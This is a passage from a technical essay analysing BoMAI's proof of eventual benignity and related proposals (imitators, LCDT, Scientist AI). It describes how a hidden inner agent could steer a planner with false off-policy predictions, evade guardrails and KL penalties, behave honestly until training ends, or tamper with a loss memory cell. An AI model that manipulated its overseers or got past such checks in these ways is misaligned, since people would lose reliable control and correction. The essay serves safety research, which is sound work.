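One thing "causally descends" from another if a path of arrows in a causal diagram leads from the second to the first. If ν models F, then a planner that maximizes reward according to ν maximizes F in the real world. Hypothesis T from the memory-tampering example models the typed score, which depends only on the room, so T is benign. Hypothesis M models the stored number, which also depends on the outside world. Cohen and colleagues wanted to exclude hypotheses like M.

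The BoMAI paper leaves open what the "state of the real world" is, and says that making proper timing mathematically precise would be an enormous project. The proof doesn't depend on a precise definition of either.

### Two tapes and a penalty

Each of BoMAI's hypotheses is a program for an idealized computer with two working tapes, one of unlimited length and one with a fixed number of cells, ℓ. Between episodes, the program can use the unlimited tape but can't output predictions. During an episode, it reads actions and outputs replies and scores, but it can't move along the unlimited tape, so it must compute on the fixed-length one.

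This suits an honest program, which can use the long tape between episodes to simulate the woman going home, trying the advice and coming back. It then copies the state of the room onto the short tape. Since the room is sealed, the program can pause its simulation of the rest of the world until the door opens. But M has to output the score during the episode, and the score depends on what will happen to the memory cell afterwards, so M has to fit the relevant part of the outside world onto the short tape.

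The prior multiplies a hypothesis's weight by β, a constant between 0 and 1, for each cell of the short tape. In the 2021 journal version, Cohen and colleagues also count the machine's internal states:

Space(ν) = ℓ + log₂(number of internal states)

This change closes a loophole in the 2020 definition. A machine can use its internal state as memory, and doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell. A program with enough internal states could therefore keep track of the whole room without using the short tape, and under the 2020 definition β would never penalize it.

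### The assumption and the proof

The theorem relies on the *Space Requirements Assumption*. The assumption is that, for small enough ε, the following holds with probability 1 for every episode i: any world-model that is non-benign and ε-accurate on-policy after episode i uses more space than μ, a perfectly accurate world-model.

A world-model is *ε-accurate on-policy after i* if its probability for any event in the whole future, given the agent's policy, is within ε of the true probability. This standard is strict enough that a hypothesis fails if it gives a particular score a 71% chance in every episode when the true chance is 70%, because over enough episodes its forecast of how often that score occurs will almost certainly be wrong. But the standard does not constrain off-policy predictions.

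Cohen and colleagues then prove a lemma and a theorem:

Lemma 1: lim (β → 0) inf over π of P[ from some episode on, Space(ν̂) ≤ Space(μ) ] = 1

Eventual Benignity: lim (β → 0) P[ from some episode on, ν̂ is benign ] = 1

As before, ν̂ is the MAP model. The infimum in the lemma means that the result holds whatever policy π chooses the actions.

To prove the lemma, they combine all the hypotheses that use more space than μ into a single mixture, ρ. This can only help the larger hypotheses, because if one of them has the most weight, then ρ has at least as much. They then use a result of Hutter's about how often a false hypothesis can out-predict the truth by a large factor:

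P[ P(h | ρ) / P(h | μ) ≥ c infinitely often ] ≤ 1/c

Suppose μ starts with more than 1,000 times the combined weight of all the larger hypotheses. For one of them to become the MAP model, ρ has to out-predict μ by a factor of more than 1,000, and the chance that this keeps happening forever is at most 1 in 1,000. Making β smaller increases μ's advantage, so a small enough β makes this chance as small as we like.

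The theorem then follows in a few steps:

1. With probability 1, the MAP model is ε-accurate on-policy from some episode on. This is another of Hutter's results.
2. By the lemma, the MAP model probably uses no more space than μ from some episode on.
3. Suppose the MAP model is non-benign in some episode after both of those points. It is accurate, so by the assumption it uses more space than μ. This contradicts step 2.

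The proof is short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Cohen and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, an assumption they say is shared by "all results in computer science."

The required penalty could be extreme. Under the 2020 prior, suppose the program for μ has 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the weight among programs with the same tape length. For μ to start with 1,000 times the combined weight of all programs with longer tapes, β would have to be about 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰, so each extra memory cell would reduce a hypothesis's prior weight by a factor of about 2¹⁰¹⁰. Nobody knows how small β would have to be in practice, because μ's real share is unknown.

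### Is the assumption plausible?

Cohen and colleagues argue that a model of the room and the outside world needs more memory than a model of the room alone. The journal version offers some evidence for a simpler claim, that larger environments take more memory to model. It uses the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of small control tasks. For each of ten tasks, Cohen and colleagues took the smallest neural network that scored above the median, using the width of its widest layer as a measure of memory:

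| Task | Numbers describing the state | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Width tends to grow with task size. But the last two tasks have states of the same size and networks that differ by a factor of four, so difficulty matters too. Also, these networks choose actions, and a network can choose good actions without predicting everything its environment does. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say the right test would compare an environment with a strictly larger one that contains it.

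Commenters had doubted a similar assumption in the draft, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. The draft penalized computing time and assumed that a hypothesis like M would waste some of it simulating outside events it didn't need. Joe Collman objected that simulating what the operator does after leaving might help predict how the operator thinks. David Krueger added that operators imagine what will happen after the episode when they decide how to respond, so an accurate model of the operator already contains some of that simulation. Cohen replied that the operator won't imagine everything that matters to later episodes, so a hypothesis like M would still do some extra work.

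Cohen wanted to replace the assumption with the general principle that the quickest way to simulate one course of events never includes simulating an incompatible one, but couldn't formalize the principle. Collman suspected that it was false in general. In a fractal world, for instance, every detail of one course of events might recur inside another.

Krueger's point partly applies to memory. The woman's mental picture of her kitchen already takes up some of the short tape, and M could reuse that picture. But M must also predict what will happen to a particular memory cell after she leaves, and she probably isn't thinking about that. The Space Requirements Assumption therefore seems reasonable for hypotheses like M, but Shah's hypothesis works differently.

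### Cohen's reply to Shah

In the discussion of the draft, Cohen answered Shah by treating the hypothesis as a family, with one member for each way of choosing which action to favour. Cohen argued that if a member favours actions for their effects on the outside world, its rewards match a feature that depends on outside events caused by those actions. It is therefore non-benign, and the draft's assumption excludes it. A member that chooses in some other way, such as favouring answers with an even number of letters, is benign and isn't manipulating BoMAI towards any goal in the outside world.

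Shah had also questioned whether the assumption applied, because the hypothesis reports correct rewards except where it reports zero, and those false zeros don't causally depend on outside events that the episode's actions cause. Shah later added "Never mind" and pointed to Cohen's reply.

Shah may have accepted Cohen's reply too readily. Cohen distinguishes hypotheses by why they favour an answer, but the published definition of "benign" depends only on their outputs. Suppose one program reports zero for the valve answer because of its after-effects, and another because the answer has an odd number of letters. If their outputs are the same for every sequence of actions, they model exactly the same features, so either both are benign or neither is.

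### A feature with false zeros

Applying the published definition to Shah's hypothesis gives a different answer from Cohen's. This is an analysis of the definitions rather than a published result. Let S be a set of texts that the inner agent doesn't want BoMAI to print, chosen for their after-effects. Define a feature:

F(i, j) = 0 if a text in S has appeared on the screen during episode i

F(i, j) = the score the operator typed, otherwise

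In the boiler example, S contains only answer B. The averages of F are 0.6 for A, 0 for B and 0.7 for C, which are the predictions that made the planner choose C.

F depends only on what is on the screen and what the woman types. Both are in the room, so no path of arrows leads from the episode's actions through the outside world to F. Shah's hypothesis is therefore benign under the definition.

F doesn't depend on the outside world, even though the inner agent used after-effects to choose S, because it used a forecast of them, and the forecast events don't cause the forecast. Someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast has it with them even if the rain never comes. If a guard outside the room prevented the after-effects, then under M, tricking the woman into starting the tampering would earn about 0.6 instead of 1.0, because the guard would have changed the number in the cell.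 F would still be 0 for B and 0.7 on average for C.

S can also change from one episode to the next. If the inner agent learns from the woman's next visit that her kitchen flooded, it might choose a different set. The definition allows this, since it only forbids F(i, j) from depending on the outside effects of episode i's own actions. The computer stores the history, so F can include a rule, however complicated, that works out the current S from that history.

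Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent is unambitious if it plans with a benign world-model. The planner here is unambitious, because it maximizes F and outside power wouldn't help it get more F. But the theorem doesn't protect against manipulation in this case, because the inner agent has already used F to select an answer for its after-effects.

### The definition may be too broad

The same trick works for M. For any sequence of actions, M gives a probability distribution over the next reward. We can define a feature that reads the actions from the computer's record and uses physical noise in the room, such as air motion, to draw a number from that distribution. This feature depends on nothing outside the room, and if the noise is rich enough, it has exactly the distribution that M predicts. M therefore models this feature too, so M is benign.

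Nearly any world-model would count as benign in this way, because the definition requires only that *some* suitable feature exists, however contrived. The Space Requirements Assumption, read literally, is then almost automatically true, since hardly any world-models are non-benign. The theorem would also be true, but it would exclude almost no world-models.

Cohen and colleagues clearly meant something narrower. In the journal version, they write that a non-benign model might "not model anything recognizable at all," which suggests that only recognizable features should count. The 2019 draft included an assumption to deal with contrived descriptions, which a commenter named the "no grue assumption". Grue is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour, which applies to things that are green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. When the commenter worried that some feature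 would always be arbitrarily close to the intended one, Cohen answered that there are only finitely many short English sentences. In the published paper, Cohen and colleagues dropped the assumption as obsolete when they adopted the memory penalty.

If only natural features count, such as the typed score or the stored number, an arbitrary-looking set S would presumably make F unnatural, so Shah's hypothesis would be non-benign. But the theorem would exclude it only if it used more memory than μ. The intuition behind the Space Requirements Assumption doesn't show that it would, because the hypothesis doesn't have to track the outside world during the episode.

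### What does it cost to remember S?

The inner agent can do all its planning between episodes, when the unlimited tape is available. The published prior doesn't penalize computing time, and the number of possible texts is finite because their length is limited. The agent can therefore simulate every conversation that might take place in the next episode, along with its after-effects, before the episode starts. It then only has to carry its decision into the episode.

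Listing every text in S would take far too much memory, but the inner agent can use a short rule. Suppose the mentor never writes more than 200 characters. The program could report zero for all but about one in a thousand longer texts. A 20-cell note, with about a million possible values, would determine the exceptions. Between episodes, the inner agent can work out which answer the planner would choose under each note and pick a note that leads to an answer it likes. The program predicts accurately for the mentor's answers and for the exceptions, so its false predictions are never tested.

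Even 20 extra cells of memory could be too many. In the limit, Lemma 1 excludes every hypothesis larger than μ, whether or not it is benign. With β at 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰, 20 extra cells would lower a hypothesis's prior by about 20,000 bits. The inner agent therefore needs to fit its note into the memory that an honest program already uses.

The program might be able to store the note in idle cells. The short tape has to be long enough for the program's peak memory use, and the program probably needs more memory to work out the woman's reply than to wait for the next text. In an episode with a single exchange, the note could occupy cells that would otherwise be empty. Once the program has read the text and decided whether to report zero, it can erase the note and use those cells for the simulation. This is harder in a longer conversation, because the program would need the note again on the next turn.

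The program might also save memory by not simulating the answers it rejects. Shah made a similar point about computing time, and Cohen replied that only on-policy computation counts. That reply doesn't carry over to memory, because a program's tape length is fixed in advance for all inputs. An honest program therefore needs enough memory to simulate the woman's reaction to any text, including texts that BoMAI will never print.

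The size of the saving depends on how the honest program works. Keeping track of which of N states the room is in takes log₂ N cells. If the rejected texts account for all but a billionth of the states the room could reach, ignoring them saves about 30 cells. If the honest program instead tracks every particle in the room, it probably needs about the same memory for every text, so skipping some of them saves nothing. Here are two invented cases, with no idle cells for the note:

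| Memory needed during the episode | Honest program | Manipulative, saves 10 cells | Manipulative, saves 30 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the room | 1,000 | 990 | 970 |
| The note | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,010 | 990 |

The penalty excludes the manipulative program with 1,010 cells, but it favours the one with 990. With β at 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰, using ten fewer cells gives a program an advantage of about 10,000 bits, far more than any difference in program length discussed earlier. Making β smaller, which is how the theorem achieves safety, would increase this advantage. Under the journal version's definition, the penalty also covers any extra internal states in the program that contains the inner agent, but doubling the number of states counts as only one more cell.

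### A careless rival

A program doesn't need an inner agent to save memory in this way. BoMAI's collection includes every program with every tape length, so it contains the honest program with a tape that is slightly too short. This version predicts correctly until a text requires the missing cells, and then its output is wrong. If it happens to underestimate the scores of those texts, and neither the planner nor the mentor would print them anyway, its errors are never tested. It is smaller than the honest program and doesn't have to store information about anyone's goals.

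This is a good reason to think the memory penalty might favour careless programs over manipulative ones. It isn't a proof, because the note might fit into idle cells, or the inner agent might find a more efficient way to ignore difficult texts. If the two programs need the same amount of memory, their relative weight depends on whether an agent or an agent-free procedure is simpler to specify, and Christiano and Cohen couldn't agree on that.

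The careless program may also be a counterexample to the Space Requirements Assumption. If only natural features count, the program is non-benign, because its predictions don't match the typed score for every sequence of actions. It is also accurate on-policy and uses less memory than μ, a combination the assumption rules out for non-benign programs. The program may be harmless, but the assumption is false if the texts that take the most memory to predict are ones that nobody would print. A narrow definition of "feature" therefore makes the assumption doubtful, but if the definition is broad enough to remove that doubt, the theorem excludes almost nothing. An intermediate definition may avoid both problems.

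Cohen and colleagues don't offer one in the later journal version of their paper, which keeps the same definition of benign. Its discussion of remaining concerns covers deception and blackmail by BoMAI itself, not a world-model that outputs false zeros. Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), takes another approach, developing agents that act cautiously when uncertain. Its abstract doesn't mention BoMAI or benign world-models. One of its theorems is that, for any given novel event that a mentor would never cause, a sufficiently pessimistic agent trained with that mentor's help would probably avoid causing it. That guarantee is about what happens in the world, so it doesn't depend on deciding which features a world-model's rewards represent.

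## Is a system that only predicts exposed in the same way?

Shah's hypothesis controlled BoMAI by making false predictions about answers that BoMAI never printed. This would not work on a system with no planner, because nothing in the system compares answers. Suppose the woman with the boiler instead consults an *imitator*, a program that has learned from thousands of past conversations to predict what an experienced heating engineer would write next. Training scores each prediction against what the engineer actually wrote. When she asks her question, the imitator picks a reply at random, weighted by its predicted probabilities, and prints it.

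An inner agent in this predictor can affect the world only through those probabilities, and they have to add up to 1. To make one reply likelier it must make others less likely, as in this invented case:

| Reply | Engineer's true probability | Manipulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Bleed the radiators" | 0.600 | 0.060 |
| B: "Replace the valve" | 0.399 | 0.040 |
| C: "Type in this code" | 0.001 | 0.900 |

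During training the engineer nearly always writes A or B, and either one lowers the log-probability of the manipulative hypothesis by about 3.3 bits relative to an honest one. If the manipulative hypothesis gave B a probability of 0, it would be eliminated the first time the engineer recommended a new valve, whereas in BoMAI a false zero for B carried no penalty.

If the imitator mixes its hypotheses, the inner agent's influence is also proportional to its weight. With 2% of the weight, it raises the chance of C from 0.1% to about 1.9%. By contrast, a planner that is nearly indifferent between two answers can switch completely because of a weight that small. An imitator that used only its MAP hypothesis would lose this protection. If the manipulative hypothesis ranked first, the imitator would print C nine times out of ten.

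The tests stop when training does, because nobody records what the engineer would have said once people are using the imitator. From then on, the hypothesis isn't penalized for printing C. An inner agent that can tell training from use can predict honestly until training ends, although an imitator that kept asking the engineer for help would face some further tests. As before, the woman goes home and types in the code, and its effects come long after any score. If software carries out each predicted keystroke directly, the inner agent doesn't have to persuade her.

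People can also reintroduce planning without noticing. If a homeowner asks the predictor how warm her house will be with a new valve and how warm with the code, then picks the option with the better forecast, she is doing the planner's job. She never tests the forecast for the option she rejects. A predictor's safety therefore depends on how people use it as well as how they trained it.

### Depicting an agent and pursuing its goals

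*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers what people could safely do with a predictor that they don't use to choose between plans. The paper assumes that the predictor is strictly myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and never gives a worse one now to make later predictions easier. Such a system wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, but it might predict the output of an agent that would.

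A predictor that pursues a goal moves its probabilities away from its best guess, so it loses accuracy whenever training tests those predictions. But a predictor can also depict a goal-directed agent by giving its best guess about what that agent would write. If the guess is right, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the hypothesis that produced it. The true hypothesis can therefore produce dangerous text even when no part of the predictor is manipulative.

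Hubinger and colleagues worry most about prompts that ask for something extraordinary. They treat a prompt as an observation from which the predictor infers what sort of world would contain it. Suppose the prompt is the title page, dated next year, of a complete solution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. To use invented numbers, say the chance that people write such a document unaided is 1 in 100,000. The chance that a malign superintelligence already exists in secret is 1 in 10,000, and if it exists, the chance that it publishes a fake solution to manipulate readers is 1 in 5. The chance of a fake is then 1 in 50,000, twice the chance of a solution written by people, so an accurate predictor will mostly write what the superintelligence would write.

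In chess, the most likely source of an exceptionally strong game has already changed, from a pair of brilliant human players in 1990 to a computer by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write an essay on the future of AI, and the output named "an AI writer" as the author, although they note that the model's later training may have encouraged this.

This matters even if the predictor isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a predictor to a human researcher trying hard to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher has only human abilities.

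Cohen and Hutter are less worried, at least about systems that learn from human behaviour. Gwern Branwen describes a scenario in which an imitator infers that it is writing the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that the author of such a story is a person, and people don't know how to take over the world. An accurate continuation would therefore describe the takeover in general terms, without a workable plan.

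This seems right when the predicted author is human. The prompt about alignment is different because its most likely author is no longer human. A weak predictor would still imitate the superintelligence only weakly, but that limit would disappear as predictors improved. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend asking only for work that humans could have done, up to perhaps what a highly capable group could achieve in five years, and setting the prompt in a world without powerful AI. They concede that this stops working for abilities beyond those of any human group.

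### When the data might come from a simulation

If a short program that simulates another civilization can get a high weight in BoMAI, it can also get one in a pure predictor that uses the same prior. The simulators don't need to bribe or threaten the predictor. If its leading hypothesis is that a future AI is simulating its data, it will predict whatever the simulation is going to show next, which that AI can choose. Hubinger and colleagues call this *anthropic capture*.

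Unlikely prompts make the problem worse. If a prompt reports that a random number generator produced a very convenient number, the predictor has some evidence that somebody arranged it. Better prompts can't rule out that possibility, because a simulation could contain anything that a prompt reports.

Hubinger and colleagues think the outcome depends on how the predictor models the source of its data. It might have a fixed model of the physical process that collects the data, such as a particular camera or a program that gathers web pages. A simulated camera would then count as a different camera and have no effect on the predictions. Or it might consider every process that could have produced the same data, as the universal prior does. They would prefer the fixed model but see no reliable way to get it, because a general search for explanations will include simulations. They expect that people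 would have to inspect the predictor's internal computations to be confident that it had the fixed model.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A forecast can steer events without an inner agent or a simulation. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model predicts that share prices will fall, so its users sell, and their selling causes the fall.

The predictor doesn't have to be aware of itself for this to happen. John Maxwell pointed out in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019) that Abram Demski's imaginary forecasting machine, Predict-O-Matic, might happen to include a machine of that name in its model of the world. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes how ordinary consistency checks could then produce a self-fulfilling forecast. The machine forecasts X, then calculates that publishing X would lead to X′ instead. Since Predict-O-Matic's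 forecasts usually come true, it changes the forecast to X′ and checks again. If the forecast stops changing, it is one that comes true once people hear it.

A predictor that chose its forecasts for their expected accuracy would go further. Suppose that if it announces a probability p that shares will fall, the real probability becomes:

q = 0.2 + 0.6p

The only accurate announcement is 50%, which has an expected log loss of 1 bit. If the predictor announces 84%, the real probability becomes about 70%, and the expected loss falls to 0.96 bits. The forecast is wrong, but it makes the market easier to predict. An announcement of 16% does equally well, so an arbitrary choice between two false forecasts would decide which way the market is more likely to move. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this incentive on a larger scale, because the most predictable worlds aren't generally good ones,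 and dead people, for example, are easier to predict than living ones.

Training may not produce such a predictor. In *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski argues that ordinary supervised learning, which adjusts a network towards the correct answer for each example, does little to encourage manipulation. Suppose a network could make the next question much easier by answering the current one slightly worse. Training would weaken whatever caused the worse answer. It would strengthen whatever then answered the easier question, but that might be a different part of the network, which had not contributed to the manipulation. Reinforcement learning is different because it gives earlier actions credit for later rewards.

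Demski calls a system a *partial agent* if it optimizes through some of its channels of influence and ignores others. Demski suspects that learning produces partial agents by default, because it needs repeated trials with feedback, but warns that this isn't a direct argument against inner agents. An inner agent could give short-sighted answers throughout training while having less short-sighted values. And if one coherent part of the network did both the manipulating and the exploiting, training would strengthen it.

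In the comments, Wei Dai also suggested that supervised learning might produce a system whose goal is a low number in the memory cell that records its loss. For a long time, the system would best achieve this by answering well. A sufficiently capable system might instead print text that exploited a flaw in the software reading it, and then overwrite the number. Another commenter thought training was unlikely to find this goal, since stating it requires a detailed model of the computer. Dai's scenario resembles BoMAI's memory-tampering problem, except that the system's goal is to change the number, whereas BoMAI's hypothesis M only predicts it.

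### A decision theory that ignores other agents

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, try to remove the incentive to manipulate by changing how a system reasons about its influence. LCDT stands for "lonely" causal decision theory. Before it compares actions, an LCDT agent edits its causal diagram. On every path from its own decision to another agent's decision, it cuts the last arrow, and it treats its own future decisions as another agent's. It then fills in the other agent's behaviour with an average:

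P(other agent does d) = Σₐ P(a) · P(d | a)

P(a) is a fixed guess about what the LCDT agent will do. The average over P(a) is the same whichever action the agent is considering, so the agent plans as though nobody will respond to what it does.

One test case for LCDT rewards an agent for matching a human's choice over several rounds. If the agent gets every earlier round wrong, the human will copy it in the last round, which guarantees that round's reward. The numbers are set so that an ordinary causal agent fails on purpose in the earlier rounds. An LCDT agent doesn't believe it can influence the human, so it tries to match in every round.

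Shimi and Hubinger want to use LCDT to simulate other systems, including ones that plan ahead and may be deceptive. An LCDT simulator would have no reason to alter the simulated system to make it easier to copy, but the simulated system could still deceive people. Shimi and Hubinger hope that a simulator forced to model the system explicitly would at least be easier to understand.

LCDT has serious drawbacks. An LCDT agent can't usefully ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't expect the request to have any effect. LCDT also needs a model in which agents are labelled. If the model represents a person as a collection of physical parts, none of them labelled as an agent, LCDT cuts no causal links and no longer rules out deception. An LCDT agent can also begin a long-term project, such as building a factory, if its fixed guess is that its future self will continue the work and no other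 agent stands in between.

LCDT would make BoMAI useless. BoMAI's rewards come from the operator, and if it assumed its answer had no effect on her reply, every answer would look equally good. A commenter on the post made the same point about any reinforcement learner that gets its reward directly from a person.

### Plans that don't reach the world

Hubinger and colleagues accept that any competent predictor probably needs some planning to manage its own time and attention, since it can't model the whole world in equal detail. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that this is dangerous because the part that directs attention has the goal of predicting accurately, and it could serve that goal best by first taking control of humanity and its resources.

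Cohen and Hutter call this the Attention Director Argument. They reply that the attention director could have either of two models of what its choices affect. In the narrow model, they affect only the current computation, up to the moment the prediction comes out, while in the wide model they also affect the planet where the computer stands. Both models fit everything it has observed, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no effect on its surroundings until it produces an output. The narrow model is simpler, so the attention director should believe it, and then it has no reason to try to influence anything outside the computation.

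One might object that the predictor already knows a lot about Earth, including its computers, so the wide model requires nothing extra. Cohen and Hutter answer that a description of Earth covers only the choices the attention director actually makes. To compare options, the director also needs a rule for what would happen if it chose differently, and knowing more physics wouldn't supply that rule. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's version, though the missing rule might be short in a system that has read detailed accounts of how people run systems like it. The reply also doesn't apply to Christiano's simulated civilizations, which work out by reasoning that a predictor might be reading them, rather than learning from experience what their outputs do.

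Yudkowsky's later Rational Subroutine Argument starts from the fact that an imitator of humans must be able to simulate a human making plans, so it must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning subroutine needs a goal, a set of available actions and a description of their effects, and returns only a plan. It might work out which emails to send and which payments to make to manufacture computers, but no emails go out unless something else sends them. The plan would carry itself out only if the available actions were changes to the memory of the computer running the subroutine, which imitating a person's planning doesn't require.

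This reply depends on what people connect to the output. If software executes the predicted keystrokes, the emails do go out. But they are the emails a person would have sent, and Cohen and Hutter can still rely on their basic argument that no human has ever taken control of humanity, so an imitator that did would be a very bad imitator.

They also doubt that an inner agent could behave well throughout training while waiting for a chance to misbehave. In a neural network, they argue, the only useful thing such an agent would do during training is approve the honest imitation. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training would tend to gradually remove the agent. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. It also doesn't apply to BoMAI's hypotheses, because Bayes' rule shifts weight between complete programs and never edits them. An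 inner agent that does nothing useful can therefore survive for as long as its program predicts well.

### Scientist AI and theories with hidden agendas

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a predictor as an alternative to agents. Their "Scientist AI" has a world-model that generates theories to explain data and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions. Both components track their uncertainty. The world-model can include theories about people and other agents, but Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can model agents without being one, as a scientist can study a swarm of bees without joining it.

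They want to keep the training objective independent of anything the system does in the real world, which would remove the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts. They also suggest asking the system only counterfactual questions, about situations that its answer can't influence. These measures address the incentives of the whole system, but not those of the theories inside it. For those, they rely on the prior, which they expect to favour honest theories over ones with hidden agendas. Christiano and Cohen disagreed about this, and Xu's objection still applies, since a hidden agenda needn't add to a theory's length.

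One intended use of a system that only predicts is as a guardrail, which estimates the harm that another AI's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. This use again relies on off-policy predictions, which are predictions about actions that aren't taken. A theory could exaggerate the danger of every action except the one that served its inner agent's goal, and nobody would find out, because the guardrail would block the other actions before their outcomes could be observed. If the remaining action was harmful, the theory would also have to understate that harm, and the evidence would reveal this only after the action was taken.

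### What carries over to an agent that plans

The reply to the Attention Director Argument also applies to a planner's world-model. BoMAI's hypotheses may contain parts that choose what to compute next, but those parts have no more reason than an imitator's to model their choices as affecting anything outside the calculation. The reply doesn't apply to BoMAI's planner, which has to model how its answers affect the room.

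The reply to the Rational Subroutine Argument only partly applies to BoMAI. If a hypothesis simulates the woman planning her winter, her plan stays inside the simulation. But BoMAI carries out the policy with the highest predicted reward, so an inner agent that sets those predictions can already affect the world through BoMAI's actions. Cohen and Hutter say an imitator's subroutine lacks such a connection to the world.

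A planner also lacks the safety of human-like behaviour, since it looks for high reward whether or not a person would act that way. Cohen and Hutter think agents planning over the long term pose a much greater risk than imitators. A common compromise is to let an agent seek reward but penalise it for straying too far from what a predictor of human behaviour would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models of the time as agents of this kind, and shows that the penalty is unreliable when the predictor is Bayesian.

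The boiler example shows roughly why. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for an agent that always prints C equals log₂(1/P), where P is the predictor's probability for C. Suppose the engineer would never write C, but the predictor gives it a probability of 0.001. The penalty for printing C would be infinite if measured against the engineer, but it is only about 10 bits when measured against the predictor, and a large enough reward can outweigh that. A manipulative hypothesis with 2% of the predictor's weight could reduce the penalty to less than 6 bits by giving C a probability of 0.9.

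## Which changes to the agent would close the gap?

An inner agent in BoMAI's world-model can steer the planner by predicting too high a score for the answer it wants or too low a score for better answers. Each overestimate lowers the weight of its hypothesis, but the underestimates don't.

We can compare possible repairs by giving each repaired agent the earlier choice. Answer A, "Bleed the radiators", has a true average reward of 0.6, and the mentor has tested it. Answer B, "Replace the valve", averages 0.9, but the mentor never gives it. Answer C, the code for the boiler, averages 0.7, and the inner agent's goal is to have BoMAI print it. An ideal repair would make BoMAI print B. One that makes it print A is safe but gives up a third of the available reward.

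### Testing the answers the planner rejects

If BoMAI sometimes printed answers that its planner had rejected, underreporting would become as risky as overpromising. If each test of B reduced the manipulative hypothesis's lead by 9.8 bits, as the broken promises did earlier, three tests would eliminate a 20-bit lead, and BoMAI would start printing B.

The difficulty is choosing what to test. With an alphabet of 30 characters there are about 10²⁹⁵ texts of 200 characters, so random tests would never reach B. The agent would have to pick the tests it expected to learn most from, and Cohen used a human explorer to avoid this kind of curiosity. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen warned that such an agent would try every computable policy until it died, even ones that killed everyone.

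Curiosity would give the inner agent a third way to steer. A hypothesis with a tenth of the weight could make a startling prediction about C. That would make C look informative, so a curious agent would print C to test the prediction. The hypothesis would lose weight when the prediction failed, but the woman would already have the code.

A person could approve each test first. However, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) points out that a mentor may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one too complicated for the mentor to stumble into. Having the mentor choose the actions is therefore safer than having the mentor approve them, but a mentor who chooses will never test B.

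### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

An agent could also treat disagreement among its leading hypotheses as a reason to ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does this. At each step it follows this procedure:

1. Rank the models of the person it is imitating by posterior weight.
2. Keep every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models above it. Here α is a small constant that the designers choose.
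3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. Choose an action with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability, ask the person to act instead.

Applied to the heating engineer from the previous section, with one honest model and one manipulative model, the procedure gives:

| Reply | Honest model | Manipulative model | Imitator |
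|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Bleed the radiators" | 0.600 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| B: "Replace the valve" | 0.399 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| C: "Type in this code" | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.001 |
| Ask the engineer | | | 0.899 |

Raising C doesn't help the manipulative model, because the imitator uses the lower number. Lowering A and B only makes the imitator call the engineer, whose reply will probably count against that model. As long as the true model is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator is never more than twice as likely as the engineer to give any particular reply.

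The true model has to stay in the set, though it doesn't have to rank first. If its prior weight is w, the probability that it always stays in is at least 1 − α/w. With w at one in a million and α at one in a billion, that lower bound is 99.9%. The designers have to set α without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on estimating w. They also assume that one of the models matches the person exactly, which they concede is often unrealistic.

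If θ is the probability of asking for help at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, they prove that:

E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The bound applies to a sum over all time, so the requests must become rarer. But α has to be smaller than w, so the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴ as w shrinks. The paper's main theorem is that a bad event that would have been sufficiently unlikely with the person acting the whole time is also unlikely with the imitator.

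They tried the method on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in 20 runs. On this small problem, the method did much better than the theorems guarantee. If the models start with equal weights, the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The limit on bad events is uninformative here unless the travel agent's own probability of causing one has more than ten billion billion zeros after the decimal point.

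Using an imitator also means giving up most of what people wanted from BoMAI. If the mentor always gives A, the imitator will too. One commenter objected that people will have a massive incentive to abandon imitation if some other method can produce superhuman systems.

If BoMAI called its mentor whenever its leading world-models disagreed about a reward, it would call because the honest and manipulative hypotheses disagree about B. The mentor would give answer A, which wouldn't resolve that disagreement, so BoMAI would have to keep calling forever or eventually ignore it. Cohen noted a difference between imitation and reinforcement learning here while defending the imitator. A manipulative model of a person has to make its false prediction where the imitator can check it, so Cohen assumed that each one would err only once. In reinforcement learning, a manipulative model can err repeatedly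 in its off-policy predictions.

### How often would it have to ask?

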